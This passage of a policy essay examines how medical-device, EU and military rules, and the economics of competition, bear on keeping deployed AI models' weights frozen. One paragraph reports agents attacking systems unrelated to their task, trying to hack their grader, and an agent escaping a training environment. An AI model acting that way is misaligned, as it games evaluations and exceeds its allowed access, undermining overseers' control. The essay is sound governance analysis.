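Few makers have used this option so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Other counts are higher. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* reports plans for 30 of 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%.

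These counts conflict. The figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek's team found in three years. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's summary. Whichever count is right, at least five in six newly authorised devices had no plan.

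Use of plans seems to be growing, as the FDA cleared 22 of those 34 radiology devices in 2025 alone. A hospital could learn from their public summaries that a device might change, but not how its maker would monitor performance continuously or what decline would trigger retraining.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's rules, before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

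Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The Act therefore explicitly allows for continual learning, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. For example, nobody can yet be sure whether it would be enough for a provider to promise only that its model will learn from new patients and keep catching at least 90% of cases.

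Article 15 adds a duty only for systems that keep learning. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a sepsis alarm learns from hospital records. It warns about a patient, doctors treat her early and she never develops sepsis. In her record, the warning now looks like a false alarm, so the model learns to stop warning about patients like her. A locked model would not learn this mistake in use, although its successor could learn it from the same records.

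None of these duties binds providers yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments that mainly adjust the Act's deadlines, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments postpone the sections that regulate high-risk systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, including the guidance that makes some companies "providers" of models they modify. A duty to mark AI-generated content has also applied since 2 December 2026.

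Medical devices in Europe also fall under the older Medical Device Regulation, which can require a new assessment after a significant change. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices with static models. They give no figures for how often this happens, and the group includes someone from the device maker Philips, which has an interest in lighter rules. But *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026) also warns that makers may freeze their models because the regulation has no procedure for approving ones that learn.

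In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the device regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but doubt that it will help with open-ended learning, because a maker can list only the changes it foresees.

### Weapons that change after testing

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version does not mention learning in use, and it treats an update from learning like any other change to the system (text reproduced in Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*).

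If an armed drone retrained its target recognition after every mission, the department would have to test any changes made after the weapon's first operational tests to make sure they had not weakened critical safety features. If the drone's algorithms changed so much that the original approval no longer covered them, three senior officials would have to review the weapon before formal development and again before its use. A drone that changed its weights in mid-flight could hardly meet these requirements, because nobody would have time to test the result.

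The requirements have gaps. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or unarmed drones, and some defensive systems that attack only equipment need testing but no senior review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, notes that a single reviewing official can now request the waiver.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and requires the department to be able to correct unintended behaviour promptly. Enemies adapt, so a weapon that recognises last month's decoys may fail against new ones. In the earlier model of release intervals, this means that the daily loss from an outdated system grows very quickly in war.

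Other evidence suggests that armed forces want faster updates. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. The same month, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI models on his country's combat data. But in a guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense (2025) warned that rapid changes to a system's configuration make it harder to generalise from test results, which is also why evaluations of a model that learns in use go out of date.

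Hegseth's deadline and Ukraine's offer are both compatible with training a new version elsewhere, testing it and sending it to the front, so neither requires a weapon to learn while in use. They are evidence that armed forces would resist a strict freeze, and perhaps also long gaps between versions.

### When users change the model

Under these rules, a device maker or a military department controls each update. Wilf-Townsend, writing in Lawfare, considers what would happen if a user's ordinary work changed the model instead. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the harm by using the model but may know little about how to prevent it. The developer knows much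 more but no longer controls how the model changes.

Existing approaches to AI law are poorly suited to AI that changes after approval. The AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some duties only to models trained with large amounts of computing power, so those duties might not apply to a model below that threshold that later gained dangerous abilities. Some scholars would regulate developers' practices instead of individual models, but this would not cover changes that happen during use either.

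Wilf-Townsend discusses two other responses besides continuous monitoring and rules on how developers let their models change, but he doesn't commit to any of the four. Regulators could put more duties on companies that adapt models, and even on individual users. Courts could hold users liable for deliberately modifying a model to do something illegal, though this won't deter people who are hard to catch or can't pay damages.

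Rules on how a model may change seem the most promising because the FDA already has a working example. Under its change control plans, the maker remains responsible and has to follow the protocol even when software makes the update automatically. If the insurance software needed such a plan, its maker would have to test for discrimination before the software applied anything it learned from the agent. But a plan is much easier to write for a device with one intended use than for a general assistant, whose maker would have to set passing scores for thousands of tasks.

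### Is the law the reason?

Companies have entered the medical market even though they have to sell fixed versions. Alshahrani counted 18 authorisations of AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. These companies may have accepted the restriction because the FDA controls entry and mistakes can injure patients, or because they had little interest in selling devices that learn in use.

The second explanation is plausible for much of the market. Radiology accounts for 76% of the authorisations on the FDA's list. Software that reads scans can't learn reliably without feedback on whether its readings were right, and that feedback is often not immediately available. It may come from a biopsy weeks later, in another department's records. Chatbot developers also keep their weights fixed between versions, even though they need no comparable approval before release, so technical and commercial reasons can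 be enough to keep weights fixed.

The small number of change control plans is harder to interpret. If the law were the main obstacle to live learning, more makers might have sought advance approval for automatic updates. But the final guidance is only two years old, and Dabek's team concluded that unidentified barriers were holding makers back. Freyer and colleagues report that makers in the United States have also found that a plan's flexibility depends on what the FDA will accept.

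The law probably slows new versions more than it prevents live learning. A 151-day review gives makers a reason to retrain less often, and the increase in radiology plans after the guidance suggests that they want to avoid that review. Wellness apps and administrative health software would be a useful comparison because they fall outside the FDA's definition of a device. If they learned continuously while similar regulated products stayed locked, the law would be the more likely explanation for the difference.

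## Whether a frozen-weight norm could survive competition

No American agency decides which chatbots or coding assistants may enter the market, the way the FDA does for medical devices. A frozen-weight norm (a shared expectation or rule that deployed models do not change their weights in use) would last for chatbots and coding assistants only while companies expected to lose more than they gained by breaking it.

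### When breaking the norm pays

A company that cares only about its average profit will break the norm when:

b > r + qF

Here b is what the company would gain from updating its model live, and r is the business it would lose from customers who want stability. The chance that somebody detects the breach is q, and F is the penalty if they do, which can include fines, lost contracts, lawsuits and staff resignations.

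Suppose b is $300 million, r is $100 million and q is 0.4. The company comes out $200 million ahead before any penalty, so a penalty that it faces only 40% of the time has to reach $500 million to deter it. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $500 million |
| The chance of detection rises to 0.8 | $250 million |
| The chance of detection falls to 0.1 | $2 billion |
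| The gain rises to $500 million | $1 billion |
| No customers leave | $750 million |
| The gain falls to $100 million or less | None |

How much a company gains from live updating depends on what it could have achieved with frozen weights. In experiments, the gain ranged from about 2 to nearly 50 percentage points. A company whose product mostly looks things up would gain little, especially if its notes are good. The gain will rise if models become better at learning from a few examples.

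Losing customers is not a dependable cost of abandoning frozen weights. Many businesses want a model that stays the same, but a company could sell them a pinned version and offer everyone else the one that learns. If the company updates its weights secretly, customers leave only if they find out. The condition then becomes b > q(r + F), which raises the penalty needed in the example from $500 million to $650 million.

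What a company gains by updating its model's weights can also depend on its rivals. While every company keeps its weights frozen, none loses customers to a rival whose AI learns in use. Once one rival starts updating, a company that stays frozen may lose customers every month, so updating would prevent that loss as well as bring in new business.

Suppose F is only $300 million, with r and q as before, so that breaking the norm costs $220 million on average. If b is $200 million while everyone complies, nobody has a reason to break the norm. But if one company breaks it anyway, perhaps because it underestimates the chance of detection, b might rise to $250 million for all the others. Each of them would then profit from breaking the norm too, so a norm that had held for years could collapse within months.

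Rivals' updating could also give a company more reason to keep its weights frozen. The last company with frozen weights would attract every customer who wants stability, which raises r, and learning from users is worth less when everyone does it. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily customers switch. Most people stay with their search engine even when another one improves, but software developers often change models within weeks, so the norm would probably be harder to sustain for coding tools than for consumer chatbots.

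### Large closed laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could easily accept a norm that requires tested, fixed versions, because they already sell models that way. A strict freeze would be a much greater burden on them, because it would rule out even a tested successor that had learned from use.

Governments could enforce a norm on this group because there are few companies to watch. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*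 (2026) names the evaluation organisation METR as its assessor. Evaluators inside the company would raise q much more than tests of a model's answers could.

Companies may not be able to agree on limits by themselves. Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

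So far, governments have asked AI companies for promises. In late September, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) reports that it covers internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards, but is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke its promise would risk its reputation and perhaps some contracts, but the accord imposes no fine.

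Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. A leader benefits from rules that preserve everyone's current position, so rivals may distrust even a good norm if the leader proposes it.

Amodei is more hopeful about voluntary pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the condition above, this amounts to adding scarce researchers to r. It could help a norm that researchers care about, though the only evidence is his account of his own company.

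### Smaller product companies

Learning from customers' work is a large part of what Cursor and Engram offer. Cursor could accept a rule that versions must be tested, because it already tests every checkpoint of Composer. It would object to a rule that required three weeks of expert evaluation for each version, since that would end its five-hour cycle. A strict freeze would remove most of Engram's product.

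Fines work poorly against small companies. Suppose a start-up would gain $30 million from live updating, lose $5 million in business by doing it, and have a 10% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to reach $250 million to offset the $25 million net gain. If the start-up is worth $100 million, its owners can't lose more than that, so a larger fine adds no deterrence. Regulators would also have hundreds of companies to watch.

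Suppliers and customers are better placed to enforce the norm. A start-up that builds on a closed model can change the model's weights only if the laboratory allows it. A company that rents out AI chips could require its clients to load only approved weights, and a large customer could require fixed weights in its contract and ask for attestation. But suppliers have little reason to turn away paying clients unless the law requires it.

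### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its weights can follow the norm without giving anything up, because the file it releases never changes. If somebody downloads the weights and trains them every night, the developer has not updated anything. The norm would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the model.

Cloud companies could enforce a frozen-weight norm on models they host, but not on a business that runs an open model on its own machines. If the business uses the model only for its own work, it has no outside customers to lose and almost no chance of being caught, so it will update the weights whenever that is worth the trouble. A licence could forbid this, but the model's developer would rarely find out about a breach.

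This would not necessarily destroy the norm elsewhere. Live training takes skilled staff, good feedback and repeated tests, so most businesses would probably find notes cheaper. The norm would be in danger if a company turned an open model into an easy-to-use product that learns in use, and closed laboratories started losing customers to it.

### States in military rivalry

States have no customers to lose, but commanders want weapons that behave as they did in tests, and American rules require testing after significant changes. Faster learning could decide a war, and no court could impose a penalty large enough to outweigh that advantage, so the main deterrent is how the rival would respond.

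Suppose a state gains 10 units of military advantage a year by secretly letting its systems learn in use. When its rival finds out, it does the same. The advantage disappears, and each side then loses 3 units a year compared with mutual restraint, because accidents become more likely. Over ten years, the first state ends up 4 units worse off if the breach stays secret for two years (20 gained, 24 lost), but 9 units better off if it stays secret for three (30 gained, 21 lost). Early detection can therefore matter more than any formal punishment, but only if both states think they would be worse off if both let their systems learn.

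Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two states avoid misunderstanding an accident, but neither could use it to see what the other's models are learning.

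States might tolerate a norm of deploying only tested versions in peacetime, because an untested weapon also endangers the side using it. They would be unlikely to accept a strict freeze, and during a war they would probably shorten even the tests.

### Learning inside, snapshots outside

The most detailed forecast of how companies will behave comes from a 2026 series of posts on continual learning. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies may keep their strongest learning agents mostly internal, sharing them only with highly trusted partners who work on difficult research problems. Everyone else would get snapshots of the agent's weights, about as often as the company could test them thoroughly, with each replacing the last in customers' products.

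Most office work may not need open-ended changes to the weights. If an assistant can learn a job through readable notes and limited updates, a company has little reason to sell something riskier. The hardest work, such as research in mathematics or on cancer, might still require unlimited updates, but the company could do that work itself.

This arrangement would suit the companies' incentives. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent learn from its own engineers for two months, and evaluators then test a copy. The laboratory gets much of the benefit of continual learning, while its customers get a fixed version that nobody has to monitor for drift. Competitors also can't copy the internal agent by collecting its answers. Laboratories already release tested checkpoints every couple of months, so the main change would be how they make them.

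The forecast is conditional on regulators not objecting to a large gap between the models companies use and the models they sell, and on developers of open models putting no competitive pressure on those companies. The same post predicts that people will release open agents with unlimited updates once continual learning becomes widespread. If these agents were much more capable than the closed laboratories' snapshots, the laboratories might release similar agents of their own. The post leaves open how likely the whole scenario is.

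The best open models currently trail the leading closed ones by a few months, so an open model that learned in use would first have to close that gap. It might do so on tasks like resisting hostile users, where self-distillation helped a great deal, but probably not on tasks like fixing a software library, where weight updates helped little when the model already had good records.

The snapshots would also lack knowledge specific to one customer, such as how the biologist prepares her slides. A start-up using an open model could offer her an adapter that learned every day. So if the forecast fails, it may fail first in small, specialised markets, before any open model beats the leading ones overall.

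### The gap inside the company

A norm that covers only public deployment would permit all the learning in this forecast. A company could update an internal agent's weights every hour, let thousands of employees use it, and still tell customers truthfully that every model it sells is frozen.

Competition makes this gap hard to close. A company that uses a learning model only internally doesn't risk losing customers over it, and outsiders can't test a model they can't access. If the company stood to gain $200 million and had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to reach $2 billion to deter it. If giving evaluators the same access as employees raised that chance to 50%, a $400 million penalty would be enough.

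Internal models can also do harm without going on sale. Amodei describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Neither Amodei nor Constantin blames learning in use, so frozen weights might not have prevented these incidents. But a rule about public products would not have applied to a model still in training.

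Companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If an internal agent learned a bad habit from its work, it could pass the habit on through the code, training data or tests it prepared for its successor. Evaluators would then examine the successor without seeing the agent that shaped it.

On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a rule not to use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training the model. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives people time to study it. Reece, a software developer, agrees that the delay would limit the runaway part of the process.

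Fourteen days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends. A Reuters report in The Straits Times treats the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. According to the same report, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model. It announced all this in the month of its stock market debut, so competition evidently leaves room for some restraint, though less than Amodei recommends.

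The waiting period starts when training ends, so it would be difficult to apply to a model that never stopped learning. A model on a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's would change about 67 times in 14 days. If each update restarted the waiting period, nobody could use the model for research. If no update restarted it, the version that researchers spent two weeks studying would be about 67 updates old by the end. A company could also argue that no single update was large enough to advance the frontier. A waiting period therefore works best if the weights stay fixed while it lasts.

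A better norm would apply to any model that many employees use or that can change the company's training code, whether or not customers can buy it. Researchers would still need an exemption to study continual learning. That exemption could become a new loophole unless it limited how many people used the experimental model and what it could access.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies address competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them, and announce it publicly.

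Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the American government to act.

A company loses more by holding back once a rival has stopped doing so, so a promise to hold back whatever happened might not be believed. A conditional promise, like the ones in these clauses, is easier to make. It can even deter rivals from breaching, if each of them would prefer everyone to hold back and expects the others to match any breach.

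The weakness is that the company decides for itself when the clause applies. Under a frozen-weight norm, a laboratory might notice that a rival's assistant had become much better at remembering corrections and conclude that the rival was updating its weights, when the rival might only have improved the assistant's notes. If the laboratory then began live updating, others would have a real breach to respond to, and the norm could collapse because of a mistake.

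A safer clause would let a company relax its rules only after an outside evaluator had confirmed a rival's breach, and only as far as necessary to match the rival. The evaluator would need access to the rival as well, so a company that admits evaluators gains most when its competitors also admit them.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

The leading laboratories have recently begun to discuss shared limits in public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, started by proposing on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. He published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

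Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out the policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

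They did not specify the condition's q or F, but they did explain why they want an agreement. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that without shared rules the cautious laboratories will fall behind. A company can evidently hold back alone for a while, but it doesn't want to do so indefinitely.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but he argued that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, so it misses what models gain from later reinforcement learning, and laboratories could game it.

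*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

A limit on weight updates would also lead companies to put more work into notes, search tools and longer contexts, and they might release new versions more often. The shift towards notes could make AI safer, but more frequent releases would help only if companies still tested each one adequately.

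In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a limit on perplexity could be gamed. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. This trick would be obvious, but they expect subtler ones, so they want skilled auditors to read the training programs and data. They still support a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

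They also warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods that their company was not yet allowed to use. If the company then broke the limit, or another country stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. They still think delay can be worthwhile, because it buys time and capabilities may catch up gradually.

The exchange shows that rivals can cooperate on measurement surprisingly quickly. Within 12 days, two competitors had each published figures that laboratories rarely share. But neither company accepted a numerical limit, and it is much harder for a company to stop at a point on a curve than to publish the curve.

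### Which kind of norm would last longest

| Norm | What a company gains by breaking it | How others could detect a breach | How the norm would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict freeze | All that its weights could learn from use | Attestation reveals live updates, but a successor trained on users' records looks like any other new model | Companies abandon it or demand exceptions |
| Tested versions only | Earlier release and lower testing costs | Compare the deployed weights with those that evaluators signed | Tests become shorter and weaker |
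| Limits on drift | Any learning beyond the limit | Measure how far the model has moved from its tested state | Companies dispute or game the measure |

A strict freeze is the least stable option because the reward for breaking it grows. Companies would accumulate records of use that they could not train on, much as they would accumulate unused training methods under a perplexity limit. If the gain in the first example grew by $20 million a month, it would reach $540 million after a year, and the penalty needed to deter a violation would rise from $500 million to $1.1 billion. Better notes would slow this growth but probably not stop it.

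Under a norm of tested versions, companies can use those records every time they release a new model, so far fewer unused records build up. Breaking the norm would gain a company only a few weeks and save it the cost of the tests. If breaking it were worth $60 million but drove away $100 million of business, the norm would need no penalty. This may partly explain why laboratories already release tested versions without a law requiring it. The case for complying is weaker for a company like Cursor, whose training depends on fresh attempts.

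The main threat to this norm is that companies would gradually weaken it. If one company cut its tests from 20 days to 19, others would probably not punish it, and its rivals could then cut theirs to 18. Eventually each version might get only a two-hour test, and every company could still say that it released only tested versions. The norm would last longer if it specified the required tests and a minimum time for each, and required outside evaluators to sign the results.

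Limits on drift would let companies keep some of the benefit of live learning, so they would have less reason to break the rule than under a strict freeze, but violations would be harder to detect. Suppose a company gains $150 million by exceeding the limit and loses only $50 million of business because customers barely notice. If disagreements about how to measure drift reduce the chance of detection to 20%, the penalty needed to deter a violation is still $500 million, as in the first example, even though the gain is half as large.

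Companies would also argue over where to set the limit, as they may over perplexity. A laboratory whose models learn well from small updates would prefer a tight limit, while one that needs large updates would want a loose one. Drift limits are therefore more likely to last as an addition to tested versions, covering small updates between full evaluations, than as a replacement. If the measure proved unreliable, evaluators could suspend those updates and companies could still sell a tested version.
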